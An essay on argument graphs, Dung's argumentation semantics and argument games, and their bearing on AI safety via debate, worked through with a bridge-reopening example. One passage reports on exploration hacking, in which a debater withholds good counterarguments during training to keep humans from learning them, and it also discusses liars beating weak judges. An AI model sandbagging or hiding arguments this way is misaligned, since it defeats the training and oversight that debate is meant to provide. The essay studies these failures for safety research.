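# Computational argumentation and argument mapping as precedents for AI debate trees

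## Argument graphs and AI debate: the basic ideas

An argument graph is a set of claims or arguments joined by directed links, each marking one item as counting for or against another. People have drawn such graphs to teach logic, sort trial evidence, model reasoning on computers and organise disputes on the web. In AI safety via debate, an idea from 2018, two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides who won. The claims and replies open to the two systems branch much like an argument graph, so the older work may well help show how such debates should run and where they are likely to go wrong.

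### Claims, attacks and supports

A claim is a statement that someone puts forward as true. An argument offers one or more claims, its premises, as reasons for accepting another claim, its conclusion. If one argument counts against another, the link between them is an attack; if it counts in favour, the link is a support. Suppose a town is deciding whether to reopen a bridge after a flood, and five arguments are on the table:

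- A: Reopen the bridge, since the engineer's report says it is sound.
- B, which attacks A: The report predates the flood.
- C, which attacks B: A diver checked the piers after the flood (and, let us assume, found nothing wrong).
- D, which attacks A: The builder paid the engineer.
- E, which attacks D: The county paid, and here is the invoice.

Argument A is defeasible, which in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* means rationally compelling without being deductively valid: the premises can be true and the conclusion false, and further information can remove the support. The philosopher John Pollock, in an essay also titled *Defeasible Reasoning*, distinguished two ways further information can do this. Suppose you have seen many swans, all white, and conclude that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some are not. His testimony is a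 rebutting defeater, a reason to think your conclusion false. Then Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater because it weakens the inference from "Herbert says so" to "it is so". It gives you no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert might be right by luck.

D undercuts the engineer, just as Simon undercut Herbert. B is also an undercutter, because it attacks the inference from what an engineer found at some earlier date to the state of the bridge today. Nobody in the example rebuts the claim that the bridge is sound, for instance by reporting a cracked pier. The difference affects what a judge may conclude. If B or D succeeds, the town has lost its reason for trusting the bridge but has not gained any evidence that the bridge is dangerous.

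E attacks a third kind of target, D's premise that the builder paid. In *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken set out a formal system in which an argument can attack another argument's premise, a defeasible step in it, or the conclusion of such a step. Strictly, the conflict between E and D is mutual, because "the builder paid" and "the county paid" contradict each other. The one-way arrow from E to D records a judgement that an invoice outweighs a bare allegation. Modgil and Prakken make such judgements explicit through preferences, under which an attack succeeds only if its target is not stronger than the attacker.

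C is harder to place. It doesn't dispute the report's date, but it removes the worry that the date raised, so it attacks B. The diver's finding is also new evidence that the bridge is sound, so even this five-sentence dispute could reasonably be graphed another way, with C supporting A.

### Where argument graphs come from

The oldest tradition is the argument map, a diagram that shows people a claim with its reasons and objections. It is usually dated to Richard Whately's *Elements of Logic* (1826), although van Gelder (2009), in *earliest argument map*, points out that Whately printed a template rather than a map of an actual argument, and doubts that he was the first. In the early twentieth century, the American law professor John Henry Wigmore charted the evidence in legal cases, using shapes for facts and claims and lines for the reasoning between them. Goodwin (2000) values these charts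 because they represent how well an argument meets objections, which is close to what a debate judge needs to know. Reed, Walton and Macagno, in *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence*, trace the technique to informal logic, argumentation theory and the law of evidence. Van Gelder and colleagues wrote a series of mapping programs from the 1990s on, and by 2013 there were more than 60 systems for visualising arguments. Whether they make people reason better is a separate empirical question.

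A second tradition is mathematical. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, stripped arguments of all content. An abstract argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs drawn from it. For the bridge:

AR = {A, B, C, D, E}
attacks = {(B, A), (C, B), (D, A), (E, D)}

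This notation omits the content of the arguments, such as the floods and invoices, and has no support relation. Dung can still use it to define semantics, the rules that decide which arguments stand. His guiding principle is the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best, and his opening example is a quarrel between representatives of two countries at war. The first blames the other's government for blocking talks by refusing to recognize the first speaker's government. The second replies that the first speaker's government refuses recognition too. These two arguments attack each other, so neither side can claim victory until the first speaker adds another attack, that the other government is a terrorist one. The bridge dispute is a tree with A at the root, but Dung's frameworks can also contain loops like the one in this quarrel, which cause much of the theory's difficulty.

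Online pro–con platforms let the public build argument maps. Kialo was by 2020 the most widely adopted deliberation site with an argument-map interface. Its users place claims for and against a thesis, add further claims beneath those, and can rate how much each claim bears on the one above it. Argüman, an open-source project started in 2014 largely by developers in Turkey, let users build argument trees together and specify the type of each connection. Its public site was down by 2023. The links on these platforms come from whoever chooses to contribute, so the most damaging objection may be missing.

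None of the three traditions lays out arguments as linear prose. Pollock notes that writing out two independent sub-arguments forces one to come first, which suggests a structure the argument does not have. This problem arises well beyond philosophy, and Pollock thinks a graph is the better representation for many purposes.

### AI safety via debate

People can train an AI system by rewarding answers they judge to be good, but this stops working once the answers are too complicated for them to judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second system of equal ability look for the flaws. Both debaters see a question and state an answer, possibly the same one, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, using a criterion such as who said the most useful true thing. The game is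 zero-sum, and each debater learns through repeated play to maximise its chance of winning. After training, users can take the answer without running the debate.

The method then depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. If the claim holds, they hope the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

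Their theoretical case comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Replace the human with a fast algorithm H that reads a question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 if the first debater wins. With one statement each, the first debater can force a win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is a statement x that survives every reply y. Further rounds add further alternations of "there is" and "for all". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This class includes perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length, and it is believed to reach far beyond what the judge could work out alone or even check from a single written solution.

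Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question it could not answer alone. Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number x, and how many up to x/2. If the total is false, the count for at least one half of the range must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For numbers up to 2ⁿ this takes about n rounds, whereas a full count would cover 2ⁿ numbers. The judge only adds, subtracts and checks one number. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since real systems will not play perfectly and human judges are not algorithms.

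### One path through the tree

The prime-counting debate is short because it leaves most of the range unexamined. Irving and colleagues apply the same principle to debate in general. The debate tree contains every claim and reply that the two sides could make, and the full reason for the right answer may be the whole tree, which is far too large to show to anyone. The judge reads a transcript, which is one path from the root downwards. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on all possible continuations, yet one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were good.

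Suppose Alice defends A in the bridge dispute and Bob opposes it. Bob can open with B, which Alice answers with C, or with D, which she answers with E. Bob has no reply to C or E, so Alice should win. Now suppose the county never paid and there is no invoice, so Alice doesn't have E. D is then unanswered, and A should fall. But if Bob still opens with B, the judge reads A, B, C, the same transcript that B produces in the first case, and A seems to stand. Even a careful judge can't tell from this transcript which case is real, because the cases differ only in whether Alice can answer D, and Bob never played D.

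The judge can tell them apart by Bob's choice. If Bob knows about the payment and wants to win, he will play D whenever it would succeed. If the judge can count on that, seeing Bob play B is a sign that D would have failed. The judge's confidence about the unplayed branch therefore depends entirely on how good an opponent Bob is.

Bob also cannot repair a bad opening later. In the game as Irving and colleagues envisage it, a debater who switches to a different argument admits defeat on the first one and loses. They contrast this with competitive debating, which penalises speakers for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. In their game, refuting one is enough. This rule lets a large tree shrink to a single contentious line, and it also makes the choice of line very important.

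Their one experiment gives a small indication of how the unplayed branches of a debate tree can affect the outcome. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a judge that saw only a few pixels of each image. When shown six random pixels, the judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the games. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels, and the honest debater won 85.2% of the games. In these games, the liar had to name a false digit in advance. When the liar could instead wait and choose a digit that fit the pixels already played, the honest debater won 74.4% of the games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Committing the liar to one digit reduces the number of branches that the honest debater has to cover. I would not carry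 the numbers over to arguments in words, because the debaters could not lie about a pixel and they searched for their moves with full access to the judge.

How far a judge can rely on the opponent depends partly on the debate's design. Irving and colleagues want the two debaters closely matched, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute, and they suggest using the same trained network for both. That equalises skill, but two copies of one network are likely to overlook the same things, and if neither raises the question of who paid the engineer, D never appears. The zero-sum rule gives the debaters a reason to challenge each other, whereas rewarding both for seeming honest would invite them to agree on a falsehood.

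Training can still fail to produce an opponent who plays D. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) discuss exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain winning moves during training so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might hold back good counterarguments because it does not want humans to know about them. They had early ideas for preventing this but no robust method. The problem remains in newer designs, because debate as they describe it typically still follows one branch, with the debaters zooming in on smaller and smaller sub-problems and the human ruling only on the last. They also list obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find, as an obstacle. They report that, as of 2025, debate had improved judges' accuracy when debaters had information that the judge lacked, but this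 had not carried over to settings with little or no such gap.

Some questions are hard to settle by following a single path, even when both debaters play well. Suppose the diver saw only half the piers and the invoice covers only part of the engineer's fee. Then neither objection to A is decisive, but together they might be. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They think this works when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but leave open whether it works in general.

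### Judging a whole network

A proposal on the web forum LessWrong takes the other approach, in which AI systems submit an entire argument network for assessment. Each node contains a small piece of reasoning, with its assumptions and conclusion. Reviewers judge the nodes one at a time, preferably without knowing what the larger argument is about. A large network would have too many nodes for any group of people to review, so models that predict the reviewers' answers would do most or all of the judging. Further questions are used to check that the nodes connect properly, and a function turns the answers into a score for the network.

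The main safeguard is a test for what the proposal calls wiggle room, in which other AI systems try to build high-scoring networks for contradictory conclusions. If they succeed both for reopening the bridge and for keeping it shut, a high score under the same rules is weak evidence for either conclusion. Debate has no direct counterpart to this test. The author suggests that networks might offer firmer assurance against deception and handle more complex arguments, while debate may need less computing power and be easier to get working. The proposal is for hypothetical superhuman systems, assumes accurate prediction of human judgements, and does not specify a scoring algorithm.

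In the bridge example, a judge with the full network would see D and would notice at once if E were missing, but only if D had already been added. A system arguing for reopening has no reason to include D, and a reviewer who looks at one node at a time cannot notice an objection that nobody wrote down. The proposal lets rival systems extend a network to expose contradictions, so here too someone other than the advocate must find the payment and raise it. The rival can add D without giving up B, which a single path would not allow, but the scoring function must then determine how much each objection counts, including whether an invoice outweighs an allegation.

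## Rules that decide which arguments stand

Even if the graph contains every objection anyone can think of, the judge still needs a rule for deciding which arguments to accept. The rule shouldn't reject every argument that has an attacker, since in the bridge dispute C and E answer both objections to A. Dung therefore assesses arguments in groups, and requires that the arguments a rational person accepts can together answer every attack on any of them. An accepted argument can help defend itself by attacking its own attacker.

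### Sets that can defend themselves

Dung builds his semantics from a few properties that a set S of arguments may have:

- S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S. {A, C} is conflict-free and {A, B} is not.
- S defends an argument if, for each attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker. {C, E} defends A.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members. {A, C} fails this test because nothing in it answers D.
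- S is complete if it is admissible and also contains every argument it defends. {C, E} is admissible but not complete, since it defends A and does not contain it.

The grounded extension is the smallest complete set. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Every stable extension is also preferred, but a preferred extension may leave some outside arguments unattacked.

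Write def(S) for all the arguments that S defends. Dung calls this the characteristic function. A conflict-free set S is admissible when def(S) contains it, and complete when def(S) equals it. Enlarging S can never shrink def(S), so in a finite graph one can find the grounded extension by starting with the empty set and applying def until nothing changes. For the bridge:

def(∅) = {C, E}
def({C, E}) = {A, C, E}
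def({A, C, E}) = {A, C, E}

No argument attacks C or E, so they are accepted first. C defeats B and E defeats D, so A has no undefeated attackers and is accepted at the second step. This is called reinstatement. Whether people also regard an answered objection as fully cancelled is an empirical question.

Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, describe a way to present the same results by labelling every argument in, out or undecided. In a complete labelling, an argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, and out exactly when at least one attacker is in. All other arguments are undecided. Each complete extension corresponds to one complete labelling, in which the arguments labelled in are the members of the extension. The labels make it easier to see whether an argument is missing from an extension because an accepted argument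 defeated it or because the dispute about it is still open.

### When two reports contradict each other

Now add a sixth argument, F: a sonar survey contradicts the diver. C and F attack each other, and the other arrows stay as they were. (A survey that found damage would also be a direct reason against reopening, but an extra arrow from F to A would change none of the results below.)

The grounded iteration now stops almost at once. Only E has no attacker, so def(∅) = {E}. E defeats D but does nothing about B, C or F, so def({E}) is {E} again. There are three complete labellings:

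| Labelling | In | Out | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | E | D | A, B, C, F |
| Preferred, with the diver right | A, C, E | B, D, F | none |
| Preferred, with the sonar right | B, E, F | A, C, D | none |

The two preferred extensions, {A, C, E} and {B, E, F}, are also stable. A is credulously accepted because it belongs to one of them. Only E is sceptically accepted, because it is the only argument in both.

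Loops of three behave differently. Suppose witness A accuses B of lying, B accuses C, and C accuses A. If you accept A, you need B to defend A against C, but A attacks B, so you cannot accept both. The same problem arises if you start with B or C, so the only admissible set is the empty one. It is a preferred extension, but a useless one because it accepts no witness, and there is no stable extension. Dung gets the same result from a single argument that attacks itself.

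Dung argues that a correct graph can lack a stable extension, although some researchers took this as a sign of a mistake in the graph. His counterexample is a matching problem with five people. Two of them love each other, while the other three form a love triangle in which each loves the next. No stable arrangement exists for the three. The preferred extension still pairs the couple, whereas stable semantics pairs no one. Dung attributes the missing stable extension to the situation itself, which the graph describes correctly.

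Later semantics were designed to keep the benefits of these rules without their failures. Semi-stable semantics selects a complete labelling if no other complete labelling leaves only a proper subset of the same arguments undecided. It gives the stable extensions when any exist and still gives a result when none do. Ideal semantics takes the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension. Baroni and colleagues compare this to a meeting where each person defends one preferred labelling. The participants keep only what everyone agrees on, then give up any part of it they cannot defend.

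### Why the rules agree on a tree

These differences disappear in a finite graph without cycles. Dung proved that such a graph has exactly one complete extension, which is grounded, preferred and stable at once. (His theorem is a little more general: it covers any graph with no endless chain of attackers.)

This follows from how arguments are labelled. Because the graph is finite and has no cycles, following attacks backwards from any argument eventually leads to one that nothing attacks. Every complete labelling must label that argument "in" and every argument it attacks "out". Once these arguments are removed, the remaining graph is also finite and free of cycles, so the same step applies again. Repeating it labels every argument without ever allowing a choice, so there is only one complete labelling, and it leaves nothing undecided. The arguments labelled "in" are therefore both the smallest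 and the largest complete set, and they attack every argument outside the set. Semi-stable and ideal semantics return the same set.

A plain debate tree, in which each reply attacks only the claim above it, is a graph of this kind. The judge labels the leaves "in" and works up to the root. An argument stands if every attack on it has at least one reply that stands. The debate games of Irving and colleagues have the same alternation of "for all" and "there is". The choice between grounded, preferred and stable semantics matters only if replies can loop back or contradict each other.

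Even then, a loop doesn't always make the rules disagree. If we add an unanswered argument that the sonar device was faulty, F is out, C is in, and A wins under every one of these rules, although C and F still attack each other. More generally, according to Baroni and colleagues, the rules agree as long as the labels that start from unattacked arguments eventually settle every loop.

A transcript can also record a loop as a tree. Alice cites the diver, Bob answers with the sonar survey, Alice cites the diver again, and so on. If each repetition counts as a new node, the record has no cycles and all the rules give the same result. The last node has no attacker, so it is in, and the labels above it alternate. If the debate has a fixed number of turns, whoever has the last one wins, whether or not the bridge is safe. Designers can limit repetition, as dispute games do, or merge the repeated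 claims into one node, which restores the loop and means they have to choose a semantics.

### Who wins an unresolved dispute

Each argument is labelled accepted, rejected or undecided, but a debate usually has to end in one of the first two. Someone has to decide whether "undecided" counts as accepted or rejected, and this amounts to assigning the burden of proof.

Under the rule that Alice wins if A is in the grounded extension, she loses the dispute involving the sonar survey, although nobody has shown that the diver was wrong. Bob only has to find a contradiction that the graph does not resolve. Under the rule that Alice wins unless A is out in the grounded labelling, she wins on the same graph with the same labels. Grounded semantics is as cautious about rejecting arguments as it is about accepting them, so its caution helps whichever side doesn't carry the burden of proof.

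Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics helps the side defending the claim, because Alice needs just one self-defending position that includes A, while Bob has to show that there is none. She can often rescue A by finding something that contradicts Bob's objection, even if it is no better supported than the objection. The rule also has the awkward consequence that both debaters can win when each has a claim to defend, since B is credulously accepted too.

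Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics puts the burden back on Alice, but a lighter one than the grounded rule does. Suppose the example has no diver or sonar survey, and the flood was in April. The clerk remembers the engineer's only inspection being in May, and the mayor remembers it being in June. The two accounts attack each other, and each defeats B, the objection that the report predates the flood. There are two preferred extensions, one with the clerk's account and one with the mayor's, and A is in both. The grounded extension is still just {E}, because it contains neither account and so nothing that defeats B. Ideal semantics also leaves A out, because {A, E} does not defend A against B.

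| Alice wins if A is | Diver against sonar | Clerk against mayor |
|---|---|---|
| in the grounded extension | Bob wins | Bob wins |
| in every preferred extension | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| in at least one preferred extension | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| not out in the grounded labelling | Alice wins | Alice wins |

It is not obvious who should win the second case. The inspection came after the flood whichever witness is right. But two witnesses who disagree about the month may both be unreliable, and the graph can't represent that possibility unless someone adds it as an argument.

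Stable semantics gives the same results as preferred semantics in both of these disputes, but it is a risky rule for a contest. A losing debater could add one argument that attacks itself. If nothing else attacks that argument, the whole graph has no stable extension, even if the argument has nothing to do with the bridge. The judge then has no extension on which to base a verdict. A literal test of whether A is in every stable extension would accept A and every other argument, because there is no extension that leaves one out.

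Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *An introduction to argumentation semantics*, recommend different semantics for different uses. Stable semantics suits constraint problems such as sudoku, where finding no extension correctly means that the puzzle has no solution. They reject it for reasoning with imperfect rules of thumb, because a problem in one part of the information should not undermine conclusions about unrelated parts. For that kind of reasoning, they suggest preferred semantics for someone who wants to conclude as much as possible and grounded semantics for someone who wants to conclude as little as possible, and they call the choice partly a matter of taste. In a debate with something at stake, the choice should also depend on how harmful each mistake would be, which the graph does not show. A town that fears a collapse more than a detour, for example, has a good reason to make Alice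 carry the burden of proof.

### Objections to judging by shape alone

*Introducing the Special Issue on 20 Years of Argument-Based Inference* (Caminada and Giacomin, 2014) divides this kind of reasoning into three steps: building arguments and attacks from a body of information, using a semantics to select arguments by the structure of the graph, and reading off the conclusions of the selected arguments. The second step ignores the content of the arguments, so A would still win if C were a horoscope instead of a diver's report and the attacks stayed the same.

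A set of arguments can contain no attacks and still have conclusions that cannot all be true. Baroni and colleagues give the example of John, Mary and Suzy, who all want to ride a tandem. Each person's wish to ride is a defeasible reason to think that they will. No two of these three arguments conflict, so a set containing all of them is conflict-free. But the tandem has only two seats, so at least one of the three conclusions must be false.

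Building the graph more carefully solves the problem in this case. If Mary and Suzy ride, then John does not, and that inference is an argument against John's riding. Once the graph includes this argument and the matching ones against Mary and Suzy, the set with all three riders can no longer defend itself, and each of the three preferred extensions has two people on the tandem. The grounded extension contains only the undisputed facts, such as who wants to ride and how many seats there are. Baroni and colleagues report a proof that, with the right method of constructing arguments, every admissible set has consistent conclusions, though a set that is only conflict-free may not.

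Structured frameworks supply such methods. ASPIC+, as Modgil and Prakken describe it, builds arguments from formulas and rules, some of which are defeasible, and adds a preference ordering. Assumption-based argumentation starts from rules and a set of assumptions, and one argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of an assumption the other relies on. In the bridge dispute, the engineer's argument would assume that nothing has damaged the bridge since the inspection, and B would attack that assumption. Both frameworks produce a Dung-style graph, but a judge can now inspect the reason for every arrow.

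The kind of attack also affects which loops can arise. Baroni and colleagues cite a result that if all attacks are rebuttals, every loop consists of mutual attacks. Preferred and stable semantics then agree, provided no argument attacks itself. Undercutting attacks can form loops of any kind, including the one-way circle of three witnesses. A debate format that lets debaters challenge inferences as well as conclusions therefore needs a rule for handling such loops.

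Another complaint is that any unanswered attack, however weak, defeats the claim it targets. Without the county's invoice, a bare allegation is enough to remove A. Bob could also remove A with "the engineer looked tired", if it enters the graph as an attack and Alice doesn't answer it. In a debate with limited turns, this rewards a debater for raising more objections than the opponent has time to answer.

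The usual reply is to use preferences. The preferences in ASPIC+ could allow the engineer's report to survive a remark about tiredness. Other researchers attach preferences directly to the nodes of an abstract graph. Caminada and Giacomin report Prakken's objection that applying a preference properly requires knowing what each argument consists of and which part of it is under attack. They also describe Toshiko Wakaki's proposal to compute the acceptable sets of conclusions and then rank them. Gradual semantics instead gives each argument a numerical strength.

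Each of these repairs requires someone to supply the preferences. The formal rule gives a sensible verdict when a judge can reliably say that an invoice outweighs an allegation. But if the judge cannot tell which of two technical surveys is better, the ordering itself has to be debated, and the debaters will have a stake in the result.

The most technical objection comes from classical logic, in which a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose a system lets debaters combine defeasible arguments with classical inference. According to the diver's report the piers are sound, but according to the sonar survey they are not. Someone can join the two claims and derive that the county never paid the engineer. This new argument is absurd, but it attacks E. Under grounded semantics nothing defeats it, because both of its parts are undecided, so E becomes undecided as well, even though the condition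 of the piers has no bearing on whether the county paid.

Caminada and Giacomin point out that attempts to solve this problem in the second step, by changing the semantics, have failed. They introduce work by Yining Wu and Mikołaj Podlaszewski that instead changes how the graph is constructed and includes a proof that the change works. Researchers disagree about how widely the problem applies. Amgoud and Besnard regard Dung's framework as problematic for deductive logics in general, whereas Prakken thinks that purely deductive argumentation has limited use anyway. A fairly modest practical lesson for debates in ordinary language is that a judge should not let a debater build an argument out of two claims that contradict each other.

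### Choosing a rule for strategic debaters

Dung takes the attacks as given. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, instead model a judge who knows that both debaters only want to win. The judge has a probability for each possible scenario but doesn't know which one is true. The true scenario determines which arguments each debater can make and which debater should win. Before the debate, the judge announces a rule that gives each debater's chance of winning for every pair of arguments they might present. The debaters then choose their arguments strategically, so the debate is a Bayesian game, in which players act on incomplete information. In the main version, the error of a rule is the probability that the wrong debater wins.

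In one example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage rises have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Two economists take opposite sides, and each must submit four historical cases that the politician can check. Of 40 relevant cases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other. Both economists can easily find four, so having four good examples doesn't show which side is right.

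The politician can still learn something by asking for examples with an arbitrary feature, such as countries with seven letters in their names. The feature has no bearing on wages, but the economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit. Heckett and Conitzer turn this into a general method. The stronger side can form 35,960 sets of four cases and the weaker side only 70. The judge highlights each possible set for each debater at random, with a probability of about 0.0045, and publishes the result. A highlighted set beats an unhighlighted one, and the judge tosses a coin in advance to decide the winner for each pair of highlighted sets.

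On average, the stronger side has about 162 highlighted sets available and the weaker side about a third of one. Suppose they have x and y. Any one of the stronger side's sets beats all y of its rivals with probability 2⁻ʸ, so the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 2⁻ʸ)ˣ,

which is tiny when x is large and y is small. Averaged over the possible values of x and y, the method picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time. This requires each economist to know which cases the other has. If they don't know, the judge can publish a random ranking of all the sets and let the higher-ranked submission win. The weaker side then wins only if it happens to hold the highest-ranked set available, which has a probability of 70 in 36,030, or about 0.2%.

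Such a rule ignores content even more thoroughly than Dung's semantics, but it does so to measure how many good arguments each side has. Dung's verdicts do not depend on that number, so one unanswered objection counts as much as fifty. Heckett and Conitzer also find a use for verdicts that are neither a win nor a loss. In one of their games, every rule that always names a definite winner errs at least 5.6% of the time, while a rule that sometimes leaves the result to chance errs 5% of the time. Treating "undecided" as a coin toss may therefore be better than assigning every open dispute to the same side.

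The high accuracy depends on the politician's question being which side has more cases, because counting the available arguments nearly answers it. In the bridge dispute, counting could easily mislead, since Bob may have dozens of true but trivial complaints about the engineer and Alice may have one invoice. The judge also needs reasonable probabilities for the scenarios and a way to verify whatever the debaters submit. Even with all this written out, deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, and the table of outcomes for the wage example would have about 65 million rows and as many columns.

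In the model, both debaters make one move simultaneously. A debate with several turns fits the model if each "move" is a complete plan for responding to whatever the opponent might do, but then the judge may be unable to apply the best rule. Two plans that differ only on an unplayed branch produce the same transcript, so the judge has to give both the same result, even if the best rule would reward only one. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how much accuracy the judge loses as a result.

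## Proving a claim by playing out the dispute

A semantics evaluates every argument in a graph, but the town only needs to know whether A is accepted, and would like to see why. An argument game shows both. A proponent, Alice, puts forward A, and an opponent, Bob, attacks it. Alice then attacks his attack, and they take turns until one of them has no legal reply and loses. The semantics accepts A if Alice can win however Bob plays. Which semantics the game tests depends mostly on who may repeat a move.

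### Lines, trees and winning strategies

*Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Modgil and Caminada, 2009) sets out the general form of these games. A dispute line is a sequence of moves in which each player attacks the other's last move. The dispute tree for an argument A has A at the root and, below each argument, every argument that attacks it. A winning strategy for Alice is a finite part of this tree in which she makes the last move on every line. It must include every legal attack Bob could make on her arguments, with a reply to each.

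In the original bridge dispute, without the sonar survey, the tree has two lines:

A – B – C
A – D – E

Alice answers B with C and D with E, and Bob can attack neither reply. Her winning strategy consists of both lines, because the line through B gives the town no information about who paid the engineer.

If F is added, the tree becomes infinite unless a rule stops it. C and F attack each other, so the line A – B – C – F – C – F – … never ends.

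### Who may repeat a move

In the game for grounded semantics, Alice may not repeat an argument within a line, but Bob may. After A – B – C – F, Alice needs to attack F, but only C attacks F and she has already used it. C is also the only argument that attacks B, so she has no winning strategy, even though she would still win the line through D.

Modgil and Caminada state that in any finite graph Alice has a winning strategy exactly when her opening argument is in the grounded extension. The game is therefore sound, because a winning strategy proves membership, and complete, because Alice has a winning strategy for every member. The ban on repetition doesn't stop her from defending a claim in the grounded extension. The extension is built up from unattacked arguments, so she can always choose a defender that entered it earlier than the argument being defended, and she never has to repeat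 one.

In the game for credulous acceptance under preferred semantics, Bob, rather than Alice, is barred from repeating his own arguments within a line. Alice may repeat hers, but she may not play an argument that conflicts with one she has already played in that line. With F in the graph, the line through B runs A – B – C – F – C. Bob's only attack on C is F, which he has used, so Alice wins. She also wins the line A – D – E. Her arguments are {A, C, E}, the preferred extension in which the diver is right. Vreeswijk and Prakken published a game for credulous acceptance in 2000. For the version described here, the theorem is that Alice has a winning strategy whose arguments do not attack one another exactly when her opening argument is in some preferred extension.

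Alice's arguments must not attack one another, even across different lines, and someone has to check this. Suppose Bob also objects that the flood may have washed away the riverbed around the piers, and the only evidence against this comes from the same sonar survey. Alice can trust the diver over the sonar when she answers B, then trust the sonar over the diver when she answers the riverbed objection. She wins both lines, but no admissible set contains both replies, so A is in no preferred extension. A judge who read only one of the lines could not notice the conflict. The grounded game needs no such check, because Bob's attacks are unrestricted there and Alice's winning arguments never conflict.

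Modgil and Caminada also describe a quicker credulous game, in which Bob may not play any argument that Alice's arguments already attack. This game accepts the same claims, but because C attacks F, the line would stop at A – B – C, and anyone following it would not learn of the sonar survey. Modgil and Caminada observe that greater efficiency often means less explanation.

Sceptical acceptance needs a more complex game, in which the players put forward whole admissible sets. In the dispute between the clerk and the mayor over the month of the inspection, Alice opens with A, E and the clerk's account. Bob must answer with an admissible set that conflicts with hers, and the mayor's account alone is enough. Alice replies with A, E and the mayor's account, which is consistent with Bob's set. Bob would then have to enlarge his set until it conflicted with this one too. He can't, so A is in every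 preferred extension. In the dispute over the sonar survey, Alice opens with {A, C, E} and Bob answers with {F}. Alice has no reply, because every admissible set that contains A also contains C.

### Building arguments during the dispute

These games start from complete arguments. In *Dialectic proof procedures for assumption-based, admissible argumentation* (Dung, Kowalski and Toni, 2005), the players instead build their arguments during the game, working backwards from the conclusion.

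Suppose Bob wants to show that the engineer's report is unreliable. He finds a rule that lets him conclude this if the builder paid the engineer and the payment influenced the findings. He assumes the payment but has not yet established the influence. Alice can attack the assumption at once with the county's invoice, and this one reply defeats every way Bob might have finished the argument. But she may waste effort attacking an argument that he could never have completed. Alice has to complete all her own arguments.

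Dung and colleagues develop their procedure in three stages. They start with abstract dispute trees, which have complete arguments at their nodes, then move to concrete dispute trees, which have partly built ones, and finally to dispute derivations, which search for a winning tree step by step. Each tree has a defence set, which contains everything Alice assumes, and a set of culprits, which are the assumptions she attacks in Bob's arguments. A tree is admissible if no culprit is in the defence set, so Alice cannot attack an assumption she also relies on. Dung and colleagues prove that an admissible abstract tree always yields an admissible defence set, and that any argument whose assumptions lie within an admissible set has such a tree. A tree with no infinitely long line is always admissible.

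Dung and Thang, in *A Unified Framework for Representation and Development of Dialectical Proof Procedures*, find that the soundness of such a procedure depends on the opponent's moves and its completeness on the proponent's. Alice may "prove" a claim that should fail if the rules keep Bob from making a damaging attack, and a good claim may go unproved if they keep Alice from making a reply she needs.

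### Games in which one discussion is enough

A winning strategy covers every possible line of dispute, so a person would have to hear several disputes to be convinced by it. Caminada, in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, describes games in which winning a single discussion proves the claim. In the preferred game, Alice commits to the label "in" for an argument. Bob names an attacker, points out that she must therefore label it "out", and asks why. She must answer that question directly by naming an argument that attacks the attacker. Bob may return to any of her earlier claims, but he may not ask the same question twice.

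With the sonar survey included, a discussion could run

in(A), out(B), in(C), out(F), in(C), out(D), in(E).

At the sixth move Bob goes back to A and raises D. After Alice answers with E, he has no questions left, so she wins. Her claims and the commitments he has drawn from her form an admissible labelling, with A, C and E in and B, D and F out, so one win proves that A is in a preferred extension. Conversely, if A is in a preferred extension, Alice has a strategy that wins regardless of the order of Bob's questions.

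Bob wins if Alice cannot answer, or if the same argument ends up both in and out. Alice loses under the second condition if she tries the trick with the riverbed, because she has committed to F being out in order to save C and contradicts herself when she cites the sonar survey against the new objection. Bob doesn't need to be clever, because the discussion continues as long as he has a legal question. He can delay D but can't leave it out.

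Caminada compares this game to Socratic questioning, since it tests whether someone *can* hold a position without contradiction. His grounded game is closer to persuasion, because Alice must show that Bob *has to* accept A. She claims that A has to be the case, Bob replies that B can be, and she answers that C has to be. If the graph doesn't contain F, Bob has no attack on C, so he concedes it and retracts B. He then tries D, but Alice answers with E, so he concedes E, retracts D and finally concedes A. If the graph does contain F, Bob answers C by saying that F can be the case. Alice can then only repeat C, which ends the discussion in Bob's favour.

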